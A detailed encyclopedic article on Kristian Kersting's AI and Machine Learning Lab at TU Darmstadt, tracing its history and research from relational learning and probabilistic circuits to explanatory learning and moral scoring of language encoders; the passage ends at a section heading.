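# The Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Lab at TU Darmstadt under Kristian Kersting

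## What is the AIML Lab, and how did it come to Darmstadt?

The Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AIML) Lab is a research group in the Computer Science Department of the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) in Hesse, Germany. Kristian Kersting has led it since he moved from TU Dortmund in May 2017. The group works on machine learning, the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs improve by learning from data, and especially on ways to combine learning with explicit reasoning about an uncertain world.

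TU Darmstadt's home page for the lab describes its purpose as "Researching the foundations of reliable, human-centered AI." The research themes listed there are statistical relational AI (which combines logic with probability), generative modelling and trustworthy machine learning systems. The staff are computer scientists, cognitive scientists and engineers. They also teach the department's core courses in machine learning and AI, and supervise bachelor's and master's theses for TU Darmstadt students only.

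Kersting describes a more ambitious goal in his curriculum vitae. He and his team want computers to learn as much about the world as humans do, and just as quickly and flexibly. He breaks this goal into smaller questions, such as how a computer can learn with less data and less help, how it can use knowledge people already have, and whether people can understand what it has learned.

### How a German professorship makes a research group

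A German university group of this kind exists because of a professorship, which normally comes with a budget and some staff positions. The professor fills those positions, raises outside grants to hire more people, and decides what the group works on. Most hires are doctoral researchers, who typically hold fixed-term jobs rather than places on a taught programme. They spend several years researching a thesis, usually under the same professor, and publish papers along the way. Many also teach exercise classes and supervise students' theses.

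TU Berlin's *Meet the Group*, the staff page of a comparable machine learning group, lists the usual ranks: a chair, a senior research lead, postdoctoral researchers, doctoral researchers and student assistants. TU Darmstadt (2019) counted 312 professors and 4,450 academic, administrative and technical staff, or about 14 staff per professor. This ratio is a poor guide to the size of any one group because the staff count includes everyone from postdocs to administrators.

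Professorships have three pay grades. W1 is the junior professorship, a fixed-term post for people early in their careers. W2 and W3 are the senior grades, with W3 the higher. *Was ist eine Professur für Künstliche Intelligenz?* ("What is a professorship for artificial intelligence?"), by Kersting, Peters and Rothkopf (2019), describes how universities choose among candidates. An appointments committee of established scientists decides with the help of outside reviewers, who consider prizes, grants, teaching, time abroad and experience in running projects, but mostly publications. Reviewers read the candidate's main papers, judge their contribution and consider the standing of the places that published them. Whoever gets the post is responsible for their own research and teaching, which the paper traces to Humboldt's ideal of the university.

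So much depends on one person, and when that person moves to another university, the positions stay but some of the people may follow. In ACM SIGAI's *Interview with Kristian Kersting* (2018), Kersting called the department structure and tenure track common in the United States beneficial for AI research, though he also credited Germany with giving students free access to higher education.

### From Freiburg to Dortmund

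Kersting studied computer science at the University of Freiburg. He told ACM SIGAI that he had read about AI in popular science magazines at around 16, but first studied it in depth in a course by Bernhard Nebel at Freiburg. He stayed there for his doctorate under Luc De Raedt from 2000 to 2006, and also worked with Wolfram Burgard. His thesis on statistical relational learning, which means learning probabilistic models of objects and the relations between them, won the European AI association's 2006 prize for the best AI dissertation in Europe. In 2007 he was a postdoctoral associate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he worked under Leslie Kaelbling and also with Josh Tenenbaum and Nicholas Roy.

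Kersting began leading his first group in 2008, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (Fraunhofer IAIS) in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn. Fraunhofer, Germany's large organisation for applied research, gave him 2.5 million euros over five years through its Attract programme to build up the group. His CV lists the grant as running from 2008 to 2013 but his post as group leader as ending in 2012, when he became a professor at the University of Bonn, where he had already been lecturing alongside his Fraunhofer job.

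The Bonn post was a W1 junior professorship in the Faculty of Agriculture, for "spatio-temporal patterns in agriculture". Agriculture was a change from Kersting's thesis on logic and probability, but his work on plants lasted. He and a group of biologists used machine learning on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary camera does, to see how plants respond to stress. When ACM SIGAI asked him in 2018 what he was proudest of, he named this work first. He recalled that a journal had rejected the first paper, and that one of the biologists told him not to worry because his research had helped them a lot.

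After only about a year in Bonn, he accepted a W2 professorship for data mining at TU Dortmund in 2013, which he translated as "Associate Professor", and held it until 2017. *Curriculum vitae Prof. Dr. Kristian Kersting*, on the website of CMBB, a brain and behaviour research centre in Hesse, lists him on the department council there from 2014 and as a founding member and co-director of a Dortmund centre for data-based media analysis from 2015.

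By the end of his years in Dortmund, Kersting had eight former group members. Three had gone to goedle.io, a company he had advised since 2015. The others were at firms such as Allianz and NEC, or at universities.

### The move and the first Darmstadt group

Kersting writes on his old Dortmund web page that he moved to Darmstadt "as of May 1st, 2017", while still teaching one class in Dortmund. Two TU Darmstadt notices also give the month as May. In *Welcome Kristian Kersting* (2017), the university's Centre for Cognitive Science welcomed him as a principal investigator, and in *New at the Department* (2017), published on 14 June, the computer scientists also welcomed him.

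Neither notice gives a reason for the move. The department's announcement describes what Kersting liked about Darmstadt: its interdisciplinary profile, his colleagues' research, and a building in the middle of the city with a view over the Herrngarten park. He also hoped that Darmstadt would become a centre for machine learning and for computer science in general. New professors tend to say such things to their departments, so these remarks are weak evidence of his motive. Promotion is an obvious possible reason, since German academics often have to change university to reach a higher grade, but the sources leave some doubt about which grade he held in Darmstadt in 2017.

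On the Dortmund page, Kersting named Elena Erdmann, Martin Mladenov and Alejandro Molina as current members. Of these, only Molina's own page documents the move to Darmstadt with Kersting. He took his master's degree at Freiburg in 2012, became a doctoral student in Dortmund in 2013, the year Kersting arrived there, and continued his doctorate in Darmstadt from 2017. He worked on deep models that allow efficient probabilistic inference.

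Two more doctoral researchers, Stelzner and Patrick Schramowski, started in Darmstadt in 2017. Both had just finished their master's degrees in Dortmund, where they had also done their bachelor's. Stelzner wanted machines to learn useful representations without expensive manual labelling. Schramowski, who would later work on the ethics of large AI models, had spent much of his time as a student running companies. He was chief technology officer of one firm from 2014 to 2016, then chief executive of a second and co-founder of a third, Pflegix. Kersting had been a scientific adviser to Pflegix since 2016, so he and Schramowski very likely knew each other before either came to Darmstadt.

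All three came by way of Dortmund, so it makes sense to think of the early Darmstadt group as a continuation of the Dortmund one. But this is based on only three personal pages, and people who left early or never kept a page would be missing. The early group may therefore have been less of a continuation than it appears.

The new group produced results fairly soon. TU Darmstadt announced in *TU takes part in 36. International Conference on Machine Learning 2019* (2019) that its researchers had co-authored six papers at that year's conference, including Stelzner's. The university also said it was the only German university among the 50 largest contributors to the conference, which is one of the most selective in the field.

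### From machine learning to artificial intelligence

Kersting's CV lists him as "Professor for Machine Learning" at TU Darmstadt from 2017 to 2019, and as "Full Professor for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" there since 2019.

It is unclear whether Kersting became a full professor in 2017 or in 2019. Both notices from June 2017 already call him a full professor, for "the core area Machine Learning". His own CV uses that title only for the renamed chair. The CV on the CMBB site does the same, but it probably comes from the same source and so adds little. Kersting gives his present grade as W3 without a starting date. He may have been a full professor all along and written out the title only for the renamed chair. Or the university may have used "full professor" loosely in 2017, for any permanent professorship, and promoted him in 2019. The first explanation is simpler, and the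 2017 notices that support it were written at the time, but these documents do not settle the matter as an appointment letter would.

In November 2018, Kersting told ACM SIGAI to picture AI and machine learning as concentric circles, with machine learning inside. He explained that a program that behaves intelligently can count as AI, but it is machine learning only if it is learned from data.

Three months later the same picture turned up in the paper he wrote with two Darmstadt colleagues, Jan Peters from computer science and Constantin Rothkopf from the human sciences. Their occasion was political. The German government had promised 100 new professorships in AI, and its strategy paper had left open what an AI professorship was. Kersting and colleagues start from the definition by John McCarthy, who introduced the term: AI is "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines".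 They then follow the standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in dividing the field into areas:

- problem solving
- knowledge representation and reasoning
- reasoning under uncertainty
- machine learning
- perception and vision
- natural language
- interaction with people
- robotics

AI is the outer circle and these areas lie inside it. Cognitive science, the study of natural intelligence, is its "twin discipline".

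To judge a particular candidate, the paper proposes that committees look at where the candidate publishes. Five outlets cover the whole of AI: the conferences AAAI, IJCAI and ECAI, and two journals, the *Artificial Intelligence Journal* and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. An AI professor's work should ideally appear in these, because there it has to compete with work from every other branch of the field. Someone who works in a single branch and publishes only in that branch's outlets is better described as a professor of, say, machine learning. The paper suggests the label "AI for X" for such chairs and recommends that committees check how much the research has to do with AI.

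The test rewards breadth, although the general AI conferences score lower than the specialised ones on the usual measure of prestige. Kersting and colleagues list each outlet's h5-index, the largest number h such that h of its papers from the past five years have at least h citations each. The general conferences AAAI and IJCAI score 69 and 61, while the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML score 134 and 113, and the computer vision conference CVPR scores 188. A researcher with many NeurIPS papers and none in the general outlets would therefore rank as a machine learning professor, however often others cited the work. Kersting and colleagues admit that no such measure is perfect and insist that neither paper counts nor citation counts should decide alone. Even so, the test classifies researchers by where they publish, which only approximates what their research is about.

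Kersting was also well placed to pass this test. The academic search service AMiner named him one of its 100 most influential AI scholars for 2018, based on citations to papers at only two conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. By his own standard, he was an AI professor before his title mentioned AI. The 2019 change therefore looks more like a new label for existing work than a new direction. The label may have been useful because the government was offering money for AI chairs that year, but this is a guess from the timing. The paper does not discuss Kersting's own chair, and his CV gives the year of the change without a reason.

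The group also changed its name, though the date is less certain. Its early members wrote "Machine Learning Group" or "Machine Learning Lab" on their pages, and on 29 May 2019 TU Darmstadt still described Kersting as head of the Machine Learning group. An undated biography titled *Kristian Kersting* describes him as head of the "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AIML) lab". It must date from 2019 or later, because it mentions that he is a fellow of the European AI association, an honour he received that year. The new name therefore probably came into use after May 2019, but it is unclear how long after. Schramowski's page, which has entries up to 2023, still has the old name, "Machine Learning Group", at the top.

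### The German AI Award

In the same year Kersting won the first German AI Award (Deutscher KI-Preis), a 100,000-euro prize created by the business magazine *BILANZ*. The prize was meant in particular to promote the transfer of AI knowledge to industry, and investors, entrepreneurs and university researchers were to sit on the jury, according to *Cluster Speaker Wolfram Burgard on the jury for the "German AI Prize"* from BrainLinks-BrainTools, a research cluster at the University of Freiburg. Burgard, one of the jury's 14 experts, had worked with Kersting when Kersting was a doctoral student. German AI research was small enough that a jury without such ties would have been hard to assemble.

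The ceremony took place on 26 September 2019. According to the University of Lübeck's *Prof. Dr. Rueckert Elmar won the ’German AI-Young Researcher Price 2019’*, the main prize went to Kersting, the prize for applied AI to the translation company DeepL, and the prize for young researchers to Elmar Rueckert, who worked on the fundamentals of AI.

Kersting gives the grounds for the award only as "key contributions to the advancement of Artificial Intelligence", without specifying a method, paper or application. Sources also don't fully agree on who won it. *I don’t see why machines can’t be creative*, a Goethe-Institut interview from after the founding of the Hessian AI centre, names the whole Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Lab as the winner, though the university was not yet using that name for it four months before the ceremony.

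## How did the lab get from relational learning to deep probabilistic models?

Kersting's doctoral research in Freiburg began from a limitation of Bayesian networks, a standard tool for reasoning about uncertainty. A Bayesian network has a node for each uncertain quantity and an arrow from each quantity to the ones it directly influences. The nodes with arrows into a given node are its parents, and each node has a table or formula that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities from all the nodes gives the probability of any complete set of values.

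A Bayesian network has a fixed list of nodes, but the world contains varying numbers of objects that stand in relations to one another. In *Bayesian Logic Programs*, Kersting and De Raedt give the example of computer networks. Two computer networks may follow the same general regularities, but each needs its own Bayesian network, which someone has to change whenever a component is added or removed. A Bayesian network cannot express a regularity that holds for all computer networks.

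### Rules with probabilities attached

Kersting and De Raedt's solution was to write the regularity as a logical rule and attach the probabilities to the rule. Their running example is the inheritance of height:

`height(X) | mother(Y,X), father(Z,X), height(Y), height(Z)`

In words, the height of any person X depends on who X's mother Y and father Z are and on how tall they are. The attached formula is a bell curve centred on the average of the parents' heights, with a variance of 60 (a standard deviation of about 7.7 cm). Parents of 164 and 173 cm give a curve centred on 168.5 cm. If the program includes only one parent, the curve is centred on that parent's height, and if it includes neither, on 175 cm.

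To use the rule, one adds facts about a particular family. The program then substitutes names for X, Y and Z wherever the facts allow it. Each resulting statement, such as `height(john)`, becomes a node in an ordinary Bayesian network, and the rule determines the arrows between nodes. To model another family, one changes only the facts. The family in the paper has twelve members, and its tree comes from a textbook example about a stud farm. Learning that Ann is 165 cm tall lowers the expected height of her great-grandchild John from 175 to 171.25 cm.

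When two rules apply to the same person, the modeller has to choose a combining rule. One rule might give Jef's height from his mother's and another from his father's, but neither gives it from both. A common choice for yes/no quantities is "noisy-or", which assumes that each cause has its own independent chance of producing the effect. This assumption doesn't follow from the logic and can be wrong. If two causes would separately produce a fault with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, noisy-or gives a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 when both are present.

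Kersting and De Raedt prove that a program defines exactly one probability distribution if it describes at least one quantity, no quantity influences itself, even indirectly, and each quantity is influenced by finitely many others. Family trees always meet the second condition, but many other relations don't. For example, if two friends influence each other's smoking, the obvious rule makes each friend's smoking indirectly influence itself.

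Bayesian logic programs became part of Kersting's prize-winning 2006 thesis. They belong to statistical relational learning, a field with which he has remained associated. ProLOEWE's *Honoured*, a notice from the network of Hesse's state-funded research projects, attributes his election as a fellow of the American AI association AAAI to his work on statistical relational AI and neurosymbolic learning.

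### Counting people instead of listing them

A short program can unfold into an enormous network, so a compactly written model may still need a lot of computation. Lifted inference is meant to reduce that computation by treating interchangeable objects as a group.

If each of twenty people either has flu or doesn't, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible joint states. If the model treats everyone alike, the probability of a state depends only on how many people are ill, and that number has just 21 possible values, from 0 to 20. Exactly three people are ill in 1,140 of the states, which are all equally probable, so the program calculates the probability of one and multiplies it by 1,140.

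Lifted inference saves less computation when the model has information that distinguishes people. Suppose ten of the twenty people have had a vaccine. The program now has to track one count for each group, which makes 11 × 11 = 121 combinations, still few enough to compute quickly. But if flu spreads through contacts and everyone has a different set of contacts, it matters exactly who is ill. Each person then forms a separate group, and the number of cases is back at 1,048,576. Real records often contain this kind of individual detail, so lifted inference helps most with large populations about whose members little is known.

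Kersting kept working on lifted inference after moving to Darmstadt and co-edited an introduction to it for MIT Press in 2021. But by then, several of his doctoral researchers were working on another efficient way to compute exact answers, which doesn't require symmetry in the domain being modeled.

### How a probabilistic circuit works

A probabilistic circuit is a network of sums and products whose bottom nodes, or leaves, are simple distributions. The best-known kind, the sum-product network, comes from *Sum-Product Networks* (2012), by Hoifung Poon and Pedro Domingos, who had presented it at a conference in 2011.

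A very small circuit can describe two symptoms, A and B, in a population with two hidden types of patient. Type one makes up 0.6 of the population, and its members have A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.8. Type two makes up the other 0.4, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3. Within each type the symptoms are independent, so a product node multiplies them. A sum node at the top then mixes the two types in the proportions 0.6 and 0.4. Three questions show how it works:

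- **How likely are A and B together?** The products are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The sum is 0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.456.
- **How likely is B, whatever A is?** Replace both A leaves with 1 and calculate again: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60.
- **How likely is A, given B?** Divide the first answer by the second: 0.456 / 0.60 = 0.76.

The probability of A is 0.62 before B is observed. Observing B raises it to 0.76 because B makes it more likely that the patient is of type one, even though the symptoms are independent within each type. All dependence between variables in a circuit comes from sums in this way.

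These answers are exact only if the circuit satisfies two structural conditions, decomposability and smoothness. Decomposability means that the branches under a product share no variables. If a product contained the leaf for A twice, its value would be 0.9 × 0.9 for A true and 0.1 × 0.1 for A false. Those add up to 0.82, but replacing the leaves with 1 would give 1. Smoothness means that the branches under a sum all cover the same variables. If the type-two branch had no leaf for B, it would contribute its full 0.4 both when B is true and when B is false, and the probabilities would add up to 1.4. The weights on a sum must also be non-negative and add up to 1.

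With these conditions in place, the time for such a query grows only in proportion to the size of the circuit, but the circuit may have to be very large. A neural network can combine its inputs in any way, whereas a circuit can represent a complicated dependence only by adding more branches. Poon and Domingos showed that reusing parts can make sum-product networks exponentially smaller than hierarchical mixture models, an older kind of model that can't share parts. Another useful query, finding the most probable combination of values for all the unknown variables, can in general only be approximated.

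### Molina's circuits for mixed data

Molina's early work with Kersting in Dortmund was on count data. TU Dortmund lists a 2017 paper of theirs on sum-product networks for Poisson distributions, which are a standard choice for counts. Most real tables also have columns that aren't counts, such as ages, diagnoses and yes/no answers, and someone has to choose a suitable type of distribution for each.

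Molina, Vergari and colleagues (2017), in *Sum-Product Networks for Hybrid Domains*, removed that decision. Their mixed sum-product networks learn from a table by repeatedly cutting it up:

1. If only one column is left, fit a distribution to it and make that a leaf.
2. Otherwise, look for groups of columns that are independent of each other. If there are any, make a product node and continue with each group separately.
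3. If there are none, sort the rows into two clusters, make a sum node weighted by the clusters' sizes, and continue with each cluster.

The hard part is testing whether columns are independent without knowing what kind of data they hold. The method replaces each value with its rank, passes the ranks through random wave-shaped functions, and finds the strongest linear correlation between the results. It treats two columns as dependent if this correlation exceeds a threshold. The leaves are histograms or piecewise linear curves, so the user doesn't have to choose a distribution such as a Gaussian or a Poisson.

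The version with curved leaves gave higher probability to unseen data than a conventional mixed Bayesian network on 11 of 14 standard datasets, which included medical and survey data. It lost on *breast-cancer*, *cars* and *iris*. The version with histograms won on fewer than half of the datasets, though some of its wins were large. Users no longer had to choose distributions by hand, but they still had to choose a type of leaf, and that choice affected the results.

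In another experiment in the paper, Molina and colleagues compressed each image of a handwritten digit into 16 numbers and added six yes/no labels for features such as "has a circle" or "has a vertical stroke". They then used the trained circuit to generate images from a set of labels that matched no digit but was halfway between those of a 3 and a 5. The results included 3s, 5s and shapes in between.

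Two years later, Molina, Vergari and colleagues (2019) released *SPFlow*, an open-source software library. Stelzner was also an author, with others from Tübingen, Cambridge, Bari and Waterloo in Canada. Users can write down a circuit by hand or have the library learn one from data, then ask for probabilities or draw samples. To leave a variable out of a query, they enter "nan" (not a number) in its place. The library can also translate a circuit into TensorFlow, a popular machine learning framework, or into C code to run faster. Adding a new kind of leaf takes about a dozen lines of code. In *Sum-Product Networks*, a tutorial from the same year, Kersting (2019) promoted these models as "the third wave of differentiable programming", which was a large claim because most deep learning researchers didn't use them.

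Molina's own page still describes him as a doctoral student in Darmstadt and gives no later post.

### Stelzner's circuits for finding objects

Stelzner's 2019 conference paper put circuits inside a larger model. It started from *Attend, Infer, Repeat* (2016), or AIR, which learns to find objects in unlabelled images. AIR treats an image as a set of rectangular patches, each containing an object. For each object, it must infer where the patch is and a code for the object's appearance, which a neural network turns into pixels. The two unknowns depend on each other, so learning is slow and prone to settling on a poor solution.

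*Faster Attend-Infer-Repeat with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Stelzner et al., 2019) replaced that neural network with sum-product networks. These networks can add up the probabilities of all possible appearances exactly, so only the locations of the objects remain to be inferred. The new model, SuPAIR, learned about ten times faster than AIR. Its separate background model made it more robust to noise, and it dealt consistently with objects that partly hide each other.

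*Structured Object-Aware Physics Prediction for Video Modeling and Planning* (2019) then used SuPAIR to pick out the objects in each frame of a video. SuPAIR suited this task because it gives each object a position and a size, which a model of motion can use directly. SuPAIR matters to the lab's history because it divides the work between a neural network, which proposes where the objects are, and the circuit, which computes the part that has an exact answer.

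Stelzner interned remotely at Amazon Alexa AI in the summer of 2020. His page lists nothing later except his doctorate in Darmstadt.

### Putting the logic back

Neither Molina's circuits nor Stelzner's contain logical rules. Such rules came back with neuro-symbolic AI, which joins neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. *SLASH* (2021) introduced one of the lab's neuro-symbolic systems, a programming language of the same name.

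A SLASH program combines a logic program with "neural-probabilistic predicates", which take raw data such as an image and return probabilities for statements about it. The logic program is written in answer set programming, where the programmer writes rules and a solver finds every set of statements that fits them.

A standard test for such systems is adding handwritten digits. The system is trained on pairs of images labelled only with their sum. Suppose the sum is 8. The network gives the first image a 0.5 chance of being a 1 and a 0.5 chance of being a 7, and gives the second a 0.9 chance of being a 1 and a 0.1 chance of being a 7. Only two combinations add up to 8. "1 and 7" has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and "7 and 1" has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The second is nine times as probable, so training pushes the network towards classifying the first image as a 7, even though that image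 has no label of its own.

Other languages could already do this, but Skryagin, Ochs and Dhami (2023) object in *Scalable Neural-Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* that those languages answer only limited kinds of question. An ordinary neural classifier gives only the probability of a digit given an image. If the predicate contains a circuit, the program can also compute the probability of the image given the digit, or of the two together. In their language, SLASH, the programmer uses plus and minus signs to mark which of these to compute. The researchers tested SLASH on tasks including digit addition and answering questions about pictures.

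Two digits have 100 possible readings and ten digits have ten billion, so a logic solver that considered all of them would face the same combinatorial explosion that lifted inference was meant to avoid.

### Zečević and the causal parrots

Another limit of circuits and Bayesian logic programs learned from data is that they can capture what tends to go together, but this doesn't settle what would happen if someone intervened. In a well-known example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.791. A circuit trained on those figures could correctly predict more laureates where people eat more chocolate, but that wouldn't justify handing out chocolate to produce more laureates, since national wealth probably explains both.

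Matej Zečević, who began his doctorate with Kersting in 2020, took up this problem. Unlike Molina and Stelzner, he had studied in Darmstadt, but he wrote his master's thesis at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen under Bernhard Schölkopf, a leading researcher on causality.

His best-known work is about large language models. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causality, distinguishes three levels of question: what one sees, what happens if one acts, and what would have happened otherwise. Researchers in this tradition have proved that observations alone can't in general answer questions about acting, however many there are. Language models learn from text that people wrote, yet they often answer causal questions correctly. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Parrots* that text contains causal facts people have already worked out. A model can learn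 from Wikipedia that temperature falls with altitude, without any measurements. They conjecture that a language model gets a causal question right only when the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce its training error.

They tested how well the models did but didn't prove the conjecture, which they say would be close to impossible to check fully. On 36 questions about everyday physics, GPT-3 got 61% right, Meta's OPT 19%, and Luminous, from a company in which Kersting is an investor, 11%. On 20 questions about chains of causes ("If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?"), all three got half or fewer right, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%. GPT-4 scored about 90% on the physics questions and 100% on the chains. Zečević and colleagues suspected that an earlier version of their paper had been in GPT-4's training data, but couldn't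 show it.

One of their smaller tests counts against the explanation that GPT-4 was merely reciting. It used chains of invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", about which no encyclopaedia has any causal facts, and GPT-4 answered all six questions correctly. But the questions included the causes, so the correct answers show that GPT-4 could reason from causal premises, not whether it could discover causes.

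They also asked the models to reconstruct the known causal structure of six datasets from the variable names, and judged GPT-4 just "as bad" as the others. This seems a little harsh, since GPT-4 scored best on four of the five datasets for which they scored it, on a measure that balances missed links against false ones.

Other researchers had reported much better results on a collection of 108 cause-and-effect pairs. Zečević and colleagues replied that its creators don't guarantee the answers, and that knowing from the variables' names which one causes the other differs from working it out from data. A workshop at AAAI soon took up the debate, under the title "Are Large Language Models Simply Causal Parrots?" The survey *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024) lists it along with several new tests. In one of these, co-authored by Schölkopf, models had to infer what caused what from correlations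 alone. Seventeen models scored close to chance, which supports the view that models of that time recalled causal facts better than they derived them.

All these models are several generations old, so their scores are poor evidence about current ones. The theoretical argument is less dated, but it applies only to systems that learn from passive data. The conjecture doesn't cover models that can run experiments and read the results, because they gather evidence about interventions.

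Zečević's page still lists him as a doctoral candidate. He continued to publish with the group, and the publication list of Kersting's DFKI department, *Grundlagen der Systemischen KI*, includes a 2025 paper he co-authored on "structural causal circuits". The paper extends probabilistic circuits to all three levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy, combining Zečević's subject with Molina's.

### Circuits in 2025

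Molina's mixed networks also reappeared that year in a practical tool for choosing a machine learning model's settings, such as its size. Someone has to choose these before training, and testing each choice takes a lot of computation. Automatic methods usually fit a fast stand-in model to the results so far, then search it for the most promising settings to try next. An experienced user may have a good idea of what will work, but *Hyperparameter Optimization via Interacting with Probabilistic Circuits* (Seng, Ventola and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods can take in such a hint and still try settings far from it.

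Their method uses a mixed sum-product network as the stand-in, modeling the settings and their scores together. Choosing what to try next is then a query like P(A given B) above. The program fixes the score at the best value so far, fixes any settings the user has suggested, and samples the rest. Because users can be wrong, it uses their suggestions less often over time. If it always uses them at first and the probability is multiplied by 0.9 each round, then after ten rounds it uses them about 35% of the time.

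Without hints, the method did about as well as strong existing ones. With good hints, it beat the other methods that accept them on four of five main tasks, and typically reached its own unaided best result two to ten times faster. No people took part in these tests. Seng and colleagues instead made the good hints by sampling 10,000 combinations of settings and taking values from the best one, so the speed-up is probably larger than a real user would get. The method can also get stuck if the circuit's leaves are too narrow, and fixing this adds another setting for the user to choose. The paper was a runner-up for an award at the 2025 conference on automated machine learning.

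## How did the lab come to work on explanations, moral judgement and safe generative models?

Kersting had worked with plant biologists since his time in Bonn, and in one of their joint studies a network gave the right answers for a bad reason. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. Its accuracy on hyperspectral images was 99%, which was suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

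The researchers then made a heat map for each prediction, marking the parts of the image that had influenced it most. For infected leaves, the network was relying on the agar, the nutrient jelly on which the leaf samples lay. The agar reflected light differently under these leaves, which let the network identify them in the laboratory but would not help in a field. Machine learning researchers call this a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

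### How a correction enters the training

Schramowski had come from Dortmund, and Wolfgang Stammer began his doctorate in Darmstadt in 2019. They worked on a remedy called explanatory interactive learning, in which a program shows a person its predictions and the reasons for them, and the person corrects both.

A network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing. In the plant study the loss had three parts:

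`loss = wrong answers + λ₁ × wrong reasons + λ₂ × size of the weights`

The first and last parts are standard. For the middle part, an expert marks the irrelevant regions of each image, giving a mask A that is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. At each place, the program calculates how much the network's output would change if the internal feature there changed slightly. It multiplies this sensitivity by A, squares the result and adds up the squares. A sensitivity of 0.5 at a spot on the agar therefore adds 0.25 to the sum, while the same sensitivity on the leaf adds nothing. The sum, weighted by λ₁, raises the loss when the network uses the agar, so training pushes the network towards evidence in the leaf.

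Schramowski and Stammer's team had no images without the misleading agar, so they made some by replacing the background with average values. The accuracies below give equal weight to healthy and infected leaves, so guessing would give 50%.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the background's average | 81% | 87% |
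| Background replaced with the whole image's average | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network scored four points lower on the original images, where the agar was still a useful clue. In the last test, the uncorrected network did no better than guessing.

The "interactive" part involved little interaction. A plant physiologist looked at the explanations and decided that the background was always a wrong reason, and the researchers used this one decision to make masks for all the images. The correction worked less well on ordinary colour photographs, which contain less information about the leaf. Accuracy on these fell from 89% to 87%, and the network still used the background to some extent.

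Schramowski and colleagues also described a method for models whose sensitivities nobody can calculate. It adds copies of training images with random values in the irrelevant part and the same label. On clothing pictures that had misleading patches in their corners, adding one copy per image raised accuracy from 48% to 82%.

In a separate experiment, 106 people watched a simulated AI learn a simple rule. Wrong explanations reduced their trust even when the AI's predictions were right. This supports showing people the reasons for a prediction, but a bad explanation method could turn them against a good model.

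### From pixels to concepts

A mask can mark the parts of an image that a network should ignore, but it doesn't help when the network uses the wrong property of the right part. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) gives the example of handwritten digits that each have their own colour during training. A network classified 100% of the training images correctly but only 23% of test images with different colours. Its heat map highlighted the digit, as it should, so a person had nothing to mark as wrong.

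Their solution was neuro-symbolic. One network turns the image into a table of objects, with columns for properties such as shape, size, colour and material, and a second network classifies the image from that table. A person can then correct how the second network uses a column, for instance by telling it to ignore colour.

To test this they built CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes in three classes. Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in the training images but can be any colour in the test images. An ordinary image network scored 70.3% on the test images, and correcting its heat maps raised this only to 70.8%. The two-part model scored 81.7% without correction and 91.3% with it. The older method of correcting heat maps helped more on a larger version with seven classes, where it raised the ordinary network's score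 from 84.5% to 89.3%.

Accuracy would probably be lower than 91.3% with a real user, because the researchers again simulated the user and had it supply the true rule for each class, which is most of the answer. They also tried something closer to what a real person might say, the single instruction never to use the colour grey. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Average accuracy on the other two classes must therefore have dropped from about 96% to about 83%, and the instruction seems to have caused this.

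Stammer finished his doctorate in 2025 and stayed in the lab briefly as a postdoc. He then moved to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, where he works under Bernt Schiele. Stammer now studies how AI models can reason by combining simple parts, such as objects, relations and logical statements.

### Scoring actions with yes and no

Schramowski's work on morality began with other researchers' finding that programs trained on human text pick up its prejudices, such as the association of nursing with women. In 2019 Sophie Jentzsch, Schramowski, Constantin Rothkopf and Kersting asked whether such programs pick up moral norms in the same way. *The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of their method, which has the same name.

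The method uses a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of 512 numbers. One can think of the list as an arrow, and sentences with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures the similarity, with 1 for the same direction. To score an action, the program compares a question with two opposite answers:

`score = cos(question, "Yes, I should") − cos(question, "No, I should not")`

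If "Should I kill time?" had a similarity of 0.60 to the yes answer and 0.59 to the no answer, its score would be 0.01. The wording of the question affects the score, so the program averages it over ten versions, including "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?".

Many results were sensible. "Greet my friend" scored 0.036, "kill time" 0.009 and "kill people" −0.047. But "torture prisoners" scored slightly positive, and "eat animal products" scored −0.061, worse than "kill people". The score evidently depends partly on how pleasant the words are, because the researchers found that adding pleasant adjectives could turn a negative score positive. "Harm people" scored −0.058, but harming "good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scored 0.019.

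Schramowski and Cigdem Turan also retrained the encoder on texts from different periods to see whether its norms changed. Marrying and becoming a good parent ranked high in news from 1987 and 1996–97, while going to work and to school ranked higher in news from 2008–09. This is weak evidence of moral change, because four of the five highest-ranked actions for 1987 never occur in that year's news, at least not in the wording used to test the encoder. Their scores probably come from the encoder's original training.

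### A moral direction in BERT

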